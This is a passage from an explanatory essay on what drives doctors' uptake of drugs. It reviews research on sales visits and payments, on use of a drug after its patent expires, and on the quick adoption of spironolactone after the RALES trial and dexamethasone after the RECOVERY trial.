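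In a Carnegie Mellon University news release, Larkin said that representatives kept visiting doctors at all 19 hospitals. Ending visits altogether could therefore have a larger effect than 8.7%. Larkin also said that the most common restriction was a ban on meals and other small gifts, and suggested that the gifts may therefore have an important influence.

Market share is also a poor measure of how quickly doctors take up a drug, since a drug can lose share years after its launch. *Barriers and facilitators to the uptake of new medicines into clinical practice*, a 2021 review of earlier studies, provides more direct evidence. It found that uptake of new medicines was lower and slower in organisations and areas that restricted sales visits or regulated marketing. Two of the three studies behind this finding were of high quality. Another good study found that doctors who had trained at medical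 schools that restricted industry access were less likely to use new medicines.

### How much one more visit matters

Drug companies themselves have been unsure whether sales visits are profitable. In *Are Physicians Easy Marks?*, Mizik quotes a drug executive as saying that nobody really knows whether sending representatives to doctors' offices works, but "Everyone is afraid to stop it".

*Generalizations on the effectiveness of pharmaceutical promotional expenditures* (2008) pooled 781 estimates from 58 sources. The elasticities were modest and generally higher for promotion to doctors than for advertising to consumers. They were lower in studies that accounted for the fact that companies promote more where they expect more sales. For comparison, the average elasticity for salespeople across all industries is about 0.34, so 10% more selling effort increases sales by about 3.4%. Azoulay's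 detailing estimates, 0.75 to 1.24, are far above that.

*Effects of Physician-Directed Pharmaceutical Promotion on Prescription Behaviors* (2016) found a much smaller effect. Datta and Dave tracked promotion and prescribing in one drug class among 150,000 American doctors for 24 months. They compared each doctor with the same doctor at other times, which removed lasting differences between doctors, such as the tendency of representatives to visit heavy prescribers. The elasticity was 0.06, so a 10% increase in detailing brought 0.6% more new prescriptions for the promoted drug. They concluded that most of the relationship seen in national data exists because companies aim promotion at doctors who would have prescribed the drug anyway.

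Datta and Dave's estimate is more believable than Azoulay's for the effect of a few extra visits, but it can't be scaled up to a whole launch campaign. The first visit may be how a doctor hears of a drug, while a doctor who already knows it well has little to learn from another. They found some support for this, since visits had more effect on whether doctors prescribed the drug than on how often those who prescribed it did so. Doctors may also influence colleagues who never saw the representative, and a comparison of individual doctors can miss that influence.

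The direction of the effect is much better established than its size. *Information from Pharmaceutical Companies and the Quality, Quantity, and Cost* (Spurling, Mansfield and colleagues, 2010) reviewed 58 studies of how company information affects prescribing. Of the 29 that covered sales visits, none found that visits reduced prescribing. Seventeen found only increased prescribing of the promoted drug, six had mixed results, five found no significant relationship, and one, on alpha-blockers, did not test the relationship statistically.

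Most of these studies were weak, however. Twenty-four of the 58 measured promotion and prescribing at a single point in time, so they could not show which came first. Only two were randomised trials, and neither tested ordinary sales visits, because a British health authority instructed the representatives in one and a Canadian university trained them to present evidence in the other.

Later work has mostly found the same pattern. *Association between physicians' interaction with pharmaceutical companies and their clinical practices*, a 2017 review, included eight studies of sales visits. Five linked the visits to more prescribing, lower-quality prescribing, higher spending or earlier awareness of the drug, and three had mixed results. The 2026 review found that companies now combine visits with digital contact, but that the personal relationship with a representative is still the main influence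 on what doctors intend to prescribe.

### Payments that influence colleagues

Since 2013, American drug companies have had to report their payments to doctors, including meals. *Drug Diffusion through Peer Networks* (Agha and Zeltzer, 2022) used these reports to study the new blood thinners Eliquis, Xarelto and Pradaxa. The drugs prevent strokes in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause clots. They cost more than $500 a month, many times the price of the older drug warfarin, but patients don't need the regular blood tests that warfarin requires.

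Companies spent $103 million on payments to doctors for these three drugs between 2014 and 2016. For each drug, about a third of primary care doctors and cardiologists accepted food or drink, usually during a sales visit, with a median value of $13. Fewer than 1% received speaking or consulting fees, but these fees averaged more than $2,200 each and accounted for two-thirds of the money.

Agha and Zeltzer linked the payments to Medicare prescriptions. They also identified each doctor's colleagues, counting two doctors as colleagues if they had treated at least 11 of the same Medicare patients within a year. They then checked whether a doctor prescribed more of a drug after being paid, or after a colleague was paid:

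| Payment | Increase in patients prescribed the drug |
|---|---|
| Food or drink for the doctor | 5% |
| Speaking or consulting fee for the doctor | 6% |
| Speaking or consulting fee for a colleague | 1.8% |

Agha and Zeltzer estimate that $3,000 in fees brought in about $1,600 a quarter from the paid doctor's own prescriptions and another $5,300 from colleagues' prescriptions. The effect on any one colleague is small, but doctors who received fees had more than 60 colleagues on average, and the fees went mostly to well-connected specialists. The effect was stronger between doctors who shared more patients. For example, a family doctor may see patients return from a cardiologist with a prescription for Eliquis and conclude that it is the better drug.

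Doctors who received payments were already prescribing more of the drug each quarter before the first payment. Agha and Zeltzer subtracted this trend, but their estimate for paid doctors is reliable only if the trend would have continued unchanged without the payments. The estimate for colleagues is more convincing because the company had not chosen those doctors for payment. It also barely changed when the researchers allowed for local trends, which could come from regional advertising or a medical conference.

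Altogether, the payments increased prescriptions for the three drugs by an estimated 23% over three years, and colleagues accounted for about a quarter of that increase. By late 2016, Americans were spending $7.6 billion a year on the drugs. Without the payments, they would have been spending an estimated $6.2 billion.

Suppose use of a new drug is growing by 40% a year, and promotion makes use 23% higher than it would otherwise have been. The drug then reaches any given level of use roughly seven months sooner. Seven months is a substantial gain for the company, but it is much shorter than the delays of a decade or more that people often blame on a lack of promotion.

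The 23% figure leaves out most of the drugs' launch campaigns, because the drugs went on sale between 2010 and 2012. It also combines the effect of a meal with that of the sales conversation that came with it. Agha and Zeltzer doubt that doctors change their prescribing in exchange for a $13 lunch and think the conversation matters more, but Larkin's results suggest that the gift has some effect of its own.

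The effect on colleagues may also have hidden part of the impact of hospital restrictions. Agha and Zeltzer point out in a VoxEU summary that a hospital can limit payments to its own doctors but not to the outside specialists who share their patients.

### Does promotion inform or persuade?

Drug companies argue that promotion tells doctors about useful new treatments, in which case faster uptake is good for patients. *Effects of Pharmaceutical Promotion*, a review of economic research, finds that most of the measured effects point to possible benefits, although consumer advertising sometimes leads to overtreatment. The Cato Institute's *Uncertain Diagnosis* criticises the research against promotion. It argues that doctors who go to sales presentations may already want to change what they prescribe, and that most studies look at situations where promotion could only do harm.

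The ulcer drug study partly supports the companies' view. Sales of H2 blockers responded to trials even when Azoulay held promotion constant, which should not have happened if advertising drowned out the scientific evidence, as some critics believe it does. Companies also promoted their drugs more after some kinds of good results. Azoulay cites earlier work by Leffler, who found that promotion helped new drugs with important medical advantages to establish themselves.

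Promotion could also bring treatment to people who would otherwise get none. Only about half of the atrial fibrillation patients who meet treatment guidelines receive a blood thinner, according to research that Agha and Zeltzer cite. Agha and Zeltzer found that payments increased the total number of patients on blood thinners and had little effect on warfarin use. Fischer and Albers (2007) studied 86 categories of drugs in the United States and found that detailing increased total demand. Datta and Dave found no substantial increase for the class they studied, so in some markets promotion may only move patients between brands.

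But more treatment helps only if the right patients get it. Agha and Zeltzer checked whether they did, using a standard score for the risk of serious bleeding, the main danger of blood thinners. Meals increased prescribing by 1.7% among both high-risk and low-risk patients. If representatives were teaching doctors to follow the guidelines, prescribing to high-risk patients should have fallen. The researchers also found no sign of better prescribing when they used a second score, which measures how much a patient stands to gain from treatment.

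Other studies suggest that promotion does little to improve prescribing. Spurling and colleagues found no evidence that information from drug companies improved prescribing, and some evidence that it made prescribing worse or more expensive. *Pharmaceutical promotion and GP prescription behaviour*, a Dutch study of 11 drug markets in the 1990s, found that family doctors gave little weight to price and that promotion led them to give it even less. Harvard Medical School reports that doctors at American teaching hospitals prescribed fewer antidepressants and antipsychotics for unapproved uses after the hospitals restricted sales representatives.

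Promotion helps doctors learn about a drug sooner, and it leads some untreated patients to start treatment. There is much less evidence that it helps doctors choose the right patients. Promotion can also leave out the trial result doctors most need to know, as Merck's "Cardiovascular Card" for Vioxx did.

In an editorial on the hospital study, quoted in Psychiatric News (2017), Colette DeJong and R. Adams Dudley warned that restricting visits could also carry risks if hospitals do not replace the education about new drugs that representatives provide. But representatives teach only about products their companies sell, so the more useful their teaching is, the more it disadvantages treatments that nobody promotes.

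## What happens to use when a patent expires

Loss of exclusivity is a natural experiment in which a drug becomes cheaper and usually stops being promoted at about the same time. The lower price should increase use and the end of promotion should reduce it, so if use falls, the lower price can't be the reason.

### Why companies stop promoting

Lakdawalla, Philipson and Wang (2006), in *Intellectual Property and Marketing*, explain the end of promotion with a standard economic model of advertising. In a simple version, the quantity sold, Q, depends on promotional spending, A, and price, p:

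Q = A^ε × p^(−γ)

Here ε is the elasticity of use to promotion and γ is the elasticity to price, written as a positive number.

If each unit costs c to make, the company's profit is (p − c)Q − A. It should add promotion until the last dollar spent brings in one dollar of extra margin. One more dollar of promotion sells εQ/A more units, and each unit earns p − c, so the best budget is A = ε(p − c)Q. The best price under a patent satisfies (p − c)/p = 1/γ, so the company charges a larger markup when buyers care less about price. Together, these results imply that the company should spend a fraction A/(pQ) = ε/γ of its revenue on promotion.

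With ε at 0.3 and γ at 2, that fraction is 15%. Lakdawalla and colleagues report that the American drug industry spent about 15% of its sales on marketing, so these values are at least reasonable.

After the patent expires, competition pushes the price p towards c. Once p equals c, an extra sale earns nothing and the best promotion budget is zero. Prices do not fall that far immediately. *Analysis of New Generic Markets* (2025), from the US health department's research office, ASPE, reports that prices drop 20% in markets with about three competitors. In markets with ten or more, prices are down 70% to 80% three years after the first generic. A generic maker may therefore still earn something on each pill for a while, but it would have to share any sales its promotion generated with its rivals.

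The model does not predict whether use will rise or fall. Suppose that expiry halves the price and cuts promotion by 95%, and that ε is 0.3. These values are only illustrative:

| Elasticity to price (γ) | Effect of halving the price | Effect of cutting promotion by 95% | Net change in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Use × 4.0 | Use × 0.41 | Up 63% |
| 1.2 | Use × 2.3 | Use × 0.41 | Down 6% |

The two effects cancel out when γ is about 1.3. The result also depends heavily on ε. If ε is 0.06, the elasticity Datta and Dave found for individual doctors, use would rise 92% even if γ were 1.2. If use often falls after expiry, either promotion as a whole matters much more than one extra sales visit, or the people prescribing and taking the drug hardly notice the lower price.

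The formula doesn't hold when promotion stops completely. It predicts that nobody would then use the drug, but doctors keep prescribing drugs they know.

### Use after patents expired in the 1990s

*The Unexpected Consequences of Generic Entry* (Castanheira, Ornaghi and Siotis, 2019) tracked prices, quantities and spending on sales visits, free samples and journal advertising for 95 American drugs that faced their first generics between 1994 and 2003. Companies began cutting promotion well before the patent expired. By the quarter in which generics arrived, promotion was 50% lower than three years earlier. A year later the median drop had reached close to 95%, and two years after that median spending was zero.

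After a drug's patent expired, its average price across brand and generic versions fell about 30% within a year and 50% within three years. But the quantity sold also fell, by more than 25% on average within three years. The drug's share of its market, measured in doses, dropped 31% in pharmacies and 26% in hospitals.

Many of these patients probably still got treatment, but with a more expensive drug. Castanheira and colleagues estimate that generic entry increased the market share of rival drugs still under patent by an average of 15%. Before expiry, two companies may promote similar drugs to the same doctors. When one stops, the other's representatives have less competition, and this can matter more than the new price gap.

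The difference between hospitals and pharmacies supports this explanation. A hospital often receives a fixed payment for treating a patient, so it keeps the savings from a cheaper drug. A doctor in private practice saves nothing by prescribing one, and an insured patient pays only part of the price. Castanheira and colleagues estimated a price elasticity of about 2.3 to 2.6 in hospitals and 1.5 to 1.6 in pharmacies. As the model predicts, the drug lost less of its share where buyers cared more about price. Their elasticity estimates for promotion, 1.7 to 2.3, are much less believable, because they are at the high end of earlier research and would imply that a 95% cut in promotion almost ended use of the drugs.

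Other studies of the period found smaller changes. Lakdawalla and colleagues compared prescriptions in the month before expiry with those in the month after, for drugs whose patents expired between 1992 and 2002. Use fell for about 40% of them and rose only modestly for many others. Their model suggests that the loss of promotion reduced use by more than the lower price increased it for the first year, and that the price effect became the larger of the two only after several years.

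The 2012 version of their study also separated advertised drugs from unadvertised ones. Use of the unadvertised drugs rose after expiry, which makes sense because they became cheaper and had no advertising to lose. We can't be sure that advertising explains the difference between the groups, because companies choose which drugs to advertise and the groups probably differed in other ways.

Lakdawalla and colleagues estimate that the early drop in use cost consumers at least $400,000 a month for each drug. They also calculate that the loss of promotion reduced consumers' long-run gain from expiry by about 15%, a figure they later revised to 30%. These estimates assume that people benefited from the prescriptions that promotion brought in. When doctors had been prescribing a drug to patients who didn't need it, as with many early users of Celebrex and Vioxx, a fall in use could be good for patients.

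Duflos and Lichtenberg (2012), in *Does competition stimulate drug utilization?*, studied nearly all American prescription drugs. In a report on this work for the Manhattan Institute, they found that prices and marketing each fell by about 60% after patents expired and that use did not change overall.

This result is hard to fit into the simple model. Equal percentage cuts in price and promotion cancel out only if ε equals γ, and a company in that position would spend all of its revenue on promotion, which no drug company does. Insurance probably explains the mismatch. A drug's total price can fall by 60% while what a patient pays at the pharmacy barely changes, so the lower price affects use less than the model predicts.

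### Reformulated brands

A company can also keep its sales force busy by launching a newly patented version of the drug before the old patent expires. In *Pharmaceutical Use Following Generic Entry*, Huckfeldt and Knittel (2011) studied 35 drugs for depression, high blood pressure, high cholesterol and type 2 diabetes that lost exclusivity between 1996 and 2007. They used a national household survey that records which drugs people take.

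Use of the original drug fell by almost half between two years before generics arrived and two years after. Much of this fall happened before there were any generics, when the price had hardly changed. Over the same period, companies moved their promotion to the new versions:

- Merck promoted Vytorin, a pill combining its cholesterol drug Zocor with a second drug, as Zocor approached expiry.
- Sales visits and samples for the diabetes drug Glucophage gave way to those for Glucophage XR, an extended-release version.
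- Wellbutrin SR, an antidepressant taken twice a day, had a once-daily successor in Wellbutrin XL.
- Forest Labs moved its promotion from the antidepressant Celexa to Lexapro, which contains only one of the two mirror-image forms of the molecule in Celexa. Use of Celexa fell by almost 50% between 2002 and 2004.

In each case, use of the new version rose as promotion moved to it. That doesn't prove the promotion caused the switch, since doctors and patients may prefer a new version for other reasons. For example, one pill a day is easier to remember than two. But some of the few trials comparing extended-release versions with the originals found no difference in results.

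Patients also had little financial reason to stay with the original, because their out-of-pocket costs for the drug were only about 15% lower two years after generics arrived. With a 15% price cut instead of a 50% one, the earlier example gives a 44% fall in use even when γ is 2. This is close to Huckfeldt and Knittel's figure partly by luck, since the example's other values are only illustrative, but it shows how easily lost promotion can outweigh a small discount for patients.

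The size of the fall is uncertain for two reasons. The first is that it depends on the statistical model. The main estimate includes a separate long-term trend in use for each drug. When these trends are left out, use is more stable before generics arrive, and the later drop is only marginally significant for a year and a half and not significant after that.

The size of the fall also depends on what counts as a different drug. Huckfeldt and Knittel counted metformin and extended-release metformin separately, so someone who switched from Glucophage to Glucophage XR counted as having stopped the original, although they were still taking the same active ingredient. That person mainly lost the chance to use a cheaper generic. Use of the original drugs could therefore fall by almost half while the number of people getting an effective treatment fell much less.

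### Later expiries

More recent evidence suggests the opposite. *The Regulation of Prescription Drug Competition and Market Responses* (Aitken, Berndt and colleagues, 2013) studied six widely used drugs that lost exclusivity in the United States between 2010 and 2012. The table compares monthly prescriptions (brand and generic combined) in the three months before generics arrived with those 10 to 12 months after.

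| Drug | Main use | Change, all patients | Change, Medicaid patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cozaar | High blood pressure | Up 86% | Up 20% |
| Augmentin XR | Bacterial infections | Up 368% | Down 39% |
| Ambien CR | Insomnia | Down 4% | Down 27% |
| Lipitor | High cholesterol | Up 31% | Down 25% |
| Lexapro | Depression | Up 14% | Down 19% |
| Plavix | Blood clots | Down 2% | Down 20% |

Total use rose for four of the six drugs, although the huge increase for Augmentin XR started from only about 2,300 prescriptions a month. Lexapro, which had replaced Celexa, gained users once it also became cheap.

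Six drugs are too few to establish a general rule, as Aitken and colleagues warn, and the comparison doesn't control for other changes in demand over the year. Lipitor is also a poor test of what happens when promotion stops because, according to the business school IESE, Pfizer kept promoting it for six months after generics arrived.

Use by Medicaid patients fell for five of the six drugs, which is a reason not to dismiss the earlier studies. These patients usually pay little or nothing for a prescription, so a lower price gives them no new reason to take a drug. If promotion had been supporting use, the drop after it ended should be clearest among them. But Aitken and colleagues could not tell whether the patients stopped treatment or switched to another drug, and Medicaid's own rules may have caused some of the change.

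### Why insurers may have made the difference

The growth in use came mainly from patients with commercial insurance. Aitken and colleagues think insurers' lists of covered drugs, called formularies, are an important reason. A typical formulary puts drugs into tiers, and patients pay less for generics than for brands. This gives them a reason to choose a generic over a different drug that is still under patent. For example, when Zocor went off patent in 2006, insurers moved patients from Lipitor to generic Zocor and started new patients on it.

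Pharmacists' automatic substitution of generics is a weaker explanation for the rise. It changes which company's version a patient receives after the doctor has chosen the drug, so it does not directly increase the drug's total use. Huckfeldt and Knittel also note that every state had abolished its ban on generic substitution by the mid-1980s, before the expiries of the 1990s. But substitution did become very fast. For all six drugs in the later study, generics made up 60% of prescriptions within three months. Faster substitution lets an insurer save money sooner, which gives it more reason to steer patients towards the drug.

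Low cash prices, such as the $4 generics at chain stores, may also have helped. A year after Lipitor lost exclusivity, prescriptions paid for in cash were up 89%. Some people who had skipped treatment because of its cost may have started or resumed it.

Insurers can therefore have a commercial reason to promote a generic, but their incentive is stronger for replacing one drug with another than for finding untreated patients. An insurer saves money when someone switches from an expensive brand to a cheap generic version of a similar drug. If someone who was getting no treatment starts taking the generic, the insurer has to pay for the pills, and any savings from better health may come years later or go to another insurer.

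Even the first incentive can fail. *Breaking Barriers* (2025), a report by AAM, the trade group for American generic makers, argues that coverage policies reward pharmacy benefit managers, the firms that run drug coverage for insurers, for favouring brand-name drugs. AAM has an interest in the matter, but other data show that generics now take longer to catch on. According to *Generic and biosimilar economics in a payer engineered market* (2026), by the health data company IQVIA, generics launched between 2009 and 2013 reached 57% of their peak uptake within one month on average. Over the past five years, that has taken six months. IQVIA links the slowdown to insurers' growing control over which drugs patients get.

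### Newer data and other countries

After more recent patent expiries, use has risen in some cases and fallen in others. *Estimating Costs of Market Exclusivity Extensions For 4 Top-Selling Prescription Drugs* (Hong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) covers four drugs whose generics arrived between late 2014 and early 2016. Prescriptions for one of them, Celebrex, dropped at first among both commercially insured and Medicare patients, then grew faster than before. At those rates, growth would have made up for the initial drop after about eight months in the commercial group and a year in the Medicare group.

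For the other three drugs, which treat leukaemia, multiple sclerosis and glaucoma, the monthly trend improved among commercially insured patients and worsened in Medicare. Hong and colleagues designed the study to measure the cost of delayed generics, and it had no comparison group, so these changes may have had other causes.

Results for antibiotics are also mixed. *The effect of generic market entry on antibiotic prescriptions* (2021) reports that American prescriptions for ciprofloxacin rose 12% within six months and those for levofloxacin rose 29% within a year, while those for cefdinir fell 3%. An increase in antibiotic prescriptions is not always good, because unnecessary use encourages resistant bacteria.

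American prescription data for pills that prevent HIV infection end too early to show how a price of $1 a dose would affect use, though the pills are sometimes used to argue that a lower price is not enough. *Opportunities and Challenges of Generic Pre-Exposure Prophylaxis Drugs for HIV* reports that generic competition brought the price down from about $28 a dose to $1, and that total American prescriptions fell about 1% between early 2019 and early 2021. Generics reached the market only in late 2020, and the price collapsed after two quarters of limited competition. The prescription data also cover the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic.

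Blankart and Vandoros (2024), in *Explaining why increases in generic use outpace decreases in brand name medicine*, examined 45 drugs in Germany between 2011 and 2014, several years after each had lost exclusivity. Generic prescriptions grew by more than brand prescriptions fell, by almost four prescriptions per doctor for each drug. German doctors have spending targets, so a cheaper drug lets them prescribe more without exceeding those targets. Growth was slower for drugs under "reference pricing", in which insurance pays up to a set amount and the patient covers the rest. Germany's insurers and regulators thus affected total use as well as the choice between brand and generic.

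In South Africa, by contrast, generics made no visible difference to total use of two drugs. *The impact of generics and generic reference pricing* tracked candesartan (for blood pressure) and rosuvastatin (for cholesterol) from 2012 to 2015. Candesartan use gradually fell and rosuvastatin use rose just as gradually, with no sudden change in either when generics arrived.

Original brands can also keep growing where they retain much of the market. *A Five-Year Analysis of Market Share and Sales Growth for Original Drugs* (2025) followed 48 brands in South Korea. Five years after generics arrived, the brands still had about 71% of their markets by value, and they sold about 50% more units on average than in the year before generics. A company in that position still has a reason to promote its drug, because loss of exclusivity ends promotion only when it also removes most of the profit from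 each additional sale.

### Trials that no company pays for

The older American studies suggest that promotion helps to sustain a drug's use, and the later ones suggest that insurers can sometimes do this instead. Neither group shows how fast new evidence spreads without promotion. By the time a patent expires, a company has often been promoting the drug for more than a decade, and most of the relevant doctors know what it does, so they can keep prescribing it without learning anything new. They would need new information to start prescribing an old drug to prevent a disease it was never sold for.

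Companies also have little reason to find out whether an old drug has a new use. The promotion model explains why, if the spending on A goes to a trial instead of sales visits. Once the price is close to the cost of making the drug, even a large increase in sales earns almost nothing. A company might patent the new use, but doctors could still prescribe existing generics for it, and pharmacists could supply any maker's version. The company can earn more by testing a new formulation or combination that it can patent, and then the evidence supports a more expensive product.

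Doctors had been using aspirin for more than a century when the Nordic ALASCCA trial, published in 2025, tested a new use for the generic drug. The Swedish Research Council, a government agency, helped pay for the trial. Patients took low-dose aspirin or a placebo after surgery for bowel cancer. All had tumours with mutations in a particular growth pathway, as did more than a third of the patients screened. In the group with the best-studied mutations, the cancer returned within three years in 7.7% of those on aspirin and 14.1% of those on placebo. Severe side effects were more common with aspirin.

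## Cheap drugs adopted quickly and promoted drugs adopted slowly

Two old generics, spironolactone for heart failure and dexamethasone for severe COVID-19, came into much wider use within months or weeks of a single trial. Sacubitril-valsartan, a patented heart failure drug with strong evidence, sold by the large drug company Novartis, was reaching only 4% of older Americans with the relevant condition in its third full year on the market. If promotion largely determined how fast treatments spread, the generics would have spread slowly even after excellent trials, and the patented drug would have spread fast. Three exceptions are too few to establish how often the promotion explanation fails, but they help to identify what else matters.

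### Spironolactone after the RALES trial

In heart failure, the heart pumps too weakly to meet the body's needs, and fluid builds up in the lungs and legs. The body also produces more aldosterone, a hormone that makes the kidneys retain salt and water and excrete potassium. The drug spironolactone blocks this hormone. Searle had sold the drug as Aldactone since about 1960, and by the 1990s it was a cheap generic.

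The Randomized Aldactone Evaluation Study (RALES) tested a low daily dose of spironolactone in 1,663 people with severe heart failure and an ejection fraction of 35% or less. They were already taking an ACE inhibitor and another diuretic. The investigators stopped the trial early, after an average follow-up of two years, because the benefit was clear. *The effect of spironolactone on morbidity and mortality in patients* (1999) reports that 35% of the spironolactone group had died, compared with 46% of the placebo group. Spironolactone prevented one death for about every nine people treated, whereas the beta-blocker in the 1982 trial prevented one for about every 38 over a similar period.

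Searle funded RALES, but generics were already on sale, so it had little reason to pay for a sales campaign. The news spread through medical channels instead. According to CHF Disease Management's *RALES study gets the fast track*, doctors began hearing about the results at a national heart meeting in November 1998. CMAJ reported that the *New England Journal of Medicine* then put the results online before printing the paper in September 1999.

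Spironolactone prescribing jumped immediately after RALES was published. *Rates of hyperkalemia after publication of the Randomized Aldactone Evaluation Study* (Juurlink et al., 2004) used records covering more than 1.3 million people aged 66 or over in Ontario, Canada. Among patients on ACE inhibitors who had recently been in hospital with heart failure, 34 per 1,000 were taking spironolactone in 1994 and 149 per 1,000 by late 2001.

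Spironolactone prescribing rose even more steeply in the United States. *Adoption of spironolactone therapy for older patients with heart failure* (Masoudi et al., 2005) compared two national samples of Medicare patients leaving hospital with heart failure and a weakened heart. Doctors prescribed spironolactone to 3.0% of those discharged in the year to March 1999 and to 21.3% in the year to June 2001.

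### High potassium and stalled use

Spironolactone reduces the loss of potassium, so blood potassium can rise enough to cause a fatal heart rhythm. ACE inhibitors also raise potassium, so people taking both drugs need regular blood tests. Serious cases of high potassium were rare in RALES, occurring in 14 people on spironolactone and 10 on placebo, according to *Hypotension and Renal Dysfunction*, a commentary on side effects in heart failure. But the trial had excluded people with poor kidney function, and its staff monitored potassium closely. *Spironolactone Therapy for Patients with Heart Failure* (Giordano, 2006) points out that ordinary practices do not monitor it that closely.

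In Ontario, hospital admissions for high potassium among these heart failure patients rose from 2.4 per 1,000 in 1994 to 11.0 per 1,000 in 2001, and associated deaths rose from 0.3 to 2.0 per 1,000. Juurlink and colleagues estimated that 2001 had 560 more admissions and 73 more hospital deaths (95% confidence interval, 27 to 120) than expected from earlier trends. They found no significant fall in deaths from all causes.

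The lack of a fall in deaths is weaker evidence against the drug than it seems. Spironolactone use had risen by about 115 patients per 1,000. Even if every new user had the full 30% reduction in risk of death found in RALES, deaths in the whole group would have fallen by only about 3%, which is easy to miss. The extra deaths from high potassium were easier to detect because such deaths had been rare.

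Poor selection of patients probably caused part of the harm. In the American samples, 30.9% of prescriptions after RALES went to people who would not have qualified for the trial. Doctors prescribed the drug to 22.8% of patients whose potassium was already at or above the trial's limit, slightly more than the 21.3% rate for all patients. They also prescribed it to 17.3% of patients with severe kidney disease. But three-quarters of the patients who met the trial's criteria did not get it.

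Spironolactone use also rose steeply after RALES in Tayside, Scotland, but researchers there found no matching rise in hospital admissions for high potassium, so the harm was not inevitable. Closer monitoring may explain the difference. *Hypotension and Renal Dysfunction* similarly attributes the harm to inappropriate use and argues that doctors now cite the Ontario result to justify excessive fear of the drug.

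Later trials confirmed that the treatment works. *Mineralocorticoid receptor antagonists for heart failure* (Berbenetz and Mrkobrada, 2016) pooled 15 trials of spironolactone and related drugs and found 17% fewer deaths, with the benefit limited to patients with a reduced ejection fraction. Yet use among eligible patients stalled. In a later national sample of more than 12,000 American patients eligible for this class of drug, only a third were prescribed one when they left hospital. *Retrospective review of in hospital use of mineralocorticoid receptor antagonists* (Miller and Howlett, 2015) found that 28% of eligible heart attack patients treated in Calgary between 2010 and 2012 received one.

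The American figure comes from *Barriers to Adoption of Mineralocorticoid Receptor Antagonists in Patients With Heart Failure* (Dev, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016), a survey of clinicians at a veterans' hospital in Phoenix about why they did not prescribe these drugs more. Of the 50 who answered, 45 said the drugs were easy to prescribe, but 28 named side effects as a barrier and 27 named the number of drugs their patients already took.

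In discussion groups, the clinicians also described confusion about whether the cardiologist, the hospital doctor or the family doctor should start the drug and follow it up. Some worried that patients would miss their blood tests. The survey was small and had a 17% response rate, but national data show that the worry about testing was justified. Across 122 veterans' hospitals, an average of only 37% of patients starting one of these drugs had a potassium test within 14 days.

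So spironolactone spread quickly to a minority of patients and then mostly stopped spreading. In 2001 it was used about as widely as beta-blockers had been among heart attack survivors in New Jersey a decade earlier, but it had reached that level within two years of the trial. Sales visits might have persuaded more doctors to start the drug, but unless someone also arranged the blood tests, more prescriptions would have meant more cases like those in Ontario.

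### Dexamethasone and the RECOVERY trial

Dexamethasone is a cheap steroid that doctors have used for decades to reduce inflammation. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many guidelines advised against steroids because they seemed to increase deaths from influenza and slow the clearance of related coronaviruses. A treatment committee at the University of Pennsylvania's hospitals also recommended against routine use, according to *The Penn Medicine COVID-19 Therapeutics Committee*. Others thought steroids might limit lung damage from inflammation, and no large trial had settled the question.

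RECOVERY, a British trial funded mainly by public bodies, began in March 2020 and tested several possible treatments at once in 176 National Health Service (NHS) organisations. Horby, Lim and colleagues (2020) report that 2,104 patients were assigned by chance to dexamethasone for up to ten days and 4,321 to usual care. The effect on deaths within 28 days depended on how much help the patient needed with breathing:

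| Breathing support at the start | Deaths, dexamethasone | Deaths, usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilator | 29.3% | 41.4% |
| Oxygen without a ventilator | 23.3% | 26.2% |
| None | 17.8% | 14.0% |

The last difference could be due to chance, but it gave doctors no reason to treat people who did not need oxygen. For the others, the investigators estimated that treating about 8 patients on ventilators, or about 25 on oxygen alone, would prevent one death. The University of Oxford's *Low-cost dexamethasone reduces death by up to one third in hospitalised patients* (2020) announced the result on June 16, eight days after the trial stopped enrolling patients for this comparison. No other drug had yet been found to reduce deaths from COVID-19.

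In AFP's *UK coronavirus patients to get dexamethasone steroid immediately* (2020), the British health secretary, Matt Hancock, said the country had been stockpiling dexamethasone since March, had 200,000 courses and would make it standard NHS treatment that afternoon. Mahase's *Covid-19*, in the *BMJ*, reported that every NHS hospital would receive instructions within 24 hours.

Närhi, Moonesinghe and colleagues (2022), in *Implementation of corticosteroids in treatment of COVID-19*, tracked steroid use in 237 British hospitals. In the week before the announcement, 27.5% of COVID-19 patients on oxygen received a steroid. In their statistical model, use jumped from 29% to 49% at the announcement. It kept rising until the autumn and was between 75% and 80% in January 2021.

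American hospitals adopted dexamethasone at least as quickly. Zalocusky, Rizzo and colleagues (2021), in *Evolution of Treatment Patterns for Patients Hospitalized with COVID-19*, analysed the records of 71,366 patients. The share of ventilated patients given the drug rose from 10% in the spring to more than 85% by the end of June, about two weeks after the announcement. In Japan, however, fewer than 5% of hospital patients with COVID-19 received it until July, when the national treatment guide included it. *The Japanese Guide affected the prescription of steroids for COVID-19 inpatients* reports that use then rose rapidly.

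Doctors also mostly gave steroids to the right people. In the British hospitals, 75% of patients on oxygen received a steroid in the ten months after the announcement, compared with 15% of patients with no record of oxygen treatment. In the United States, 24% of patients who met the spironolactone trial's criteria received that drug, compared with 17% of those who did not meet them. A doctor can see whether someone is on oxygen, whereas the risk from spironolactone depends on blood chemistry that may have changed since the last test.

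Some eligible patients still did not get a steroid. After adjustment for severity and other illnesses, people over 80 had about half the odds of receiving one that people under 50 had. Withholding it may sometimes have been appropriate, for example when a patient was close to death. But the pattern also fits with doctors fearing harm most when a patient is frail.

The benefit seems to have carried over into routine care. In *Dexamethasone for Inpatients With COVID-19 in a National Cohort*, Mourad, Thibault and colleagues (2023) compared American patients who received the drug early with those who did not. Among patients who needed oxygen or a ventilator, those treated died or were discharged to hospice care less often. This agrees with RECOVERY, but it is much weaker evidence because doctors chose whom to treat. In *Clinical trials and their impact on policy during COVID-19*, Glasziou, Sanders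 and colleagues (2024) conclude that the early result probably saved between half a million and two million lives worldwide.

### Why hospitals changed so quickly

Nearly every hospital doctor was thinking about COVID-19 in June 2020, and the dexamethasone result was on the news. Doctors did not have to give up a competing drug to use dexamethasone, which hospital pharmacies already stocked. Patients took it for days under nurses' supervision, so nobody had to remember to fill a prescription or attend a blood test months later.

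Hospitals had also built systems to turn new evidence into treatment orders. *A learning health system approach to the COVID‐19 pandemic* (McCreary, Kip and colleagues, 2022) describes the one used by the University of Pittsburgh's hospital network. A committee of doctors, pharmacists and managers met weekly or every two weeks to review new trials, and could change treatment rules without the usual approval process. It issued 45 versions of its guideline in about 15 months. Each change took effect at every site on the same day, with prompts in the electronic ordering system, and local pharmacists checked prescriptions against the rules.

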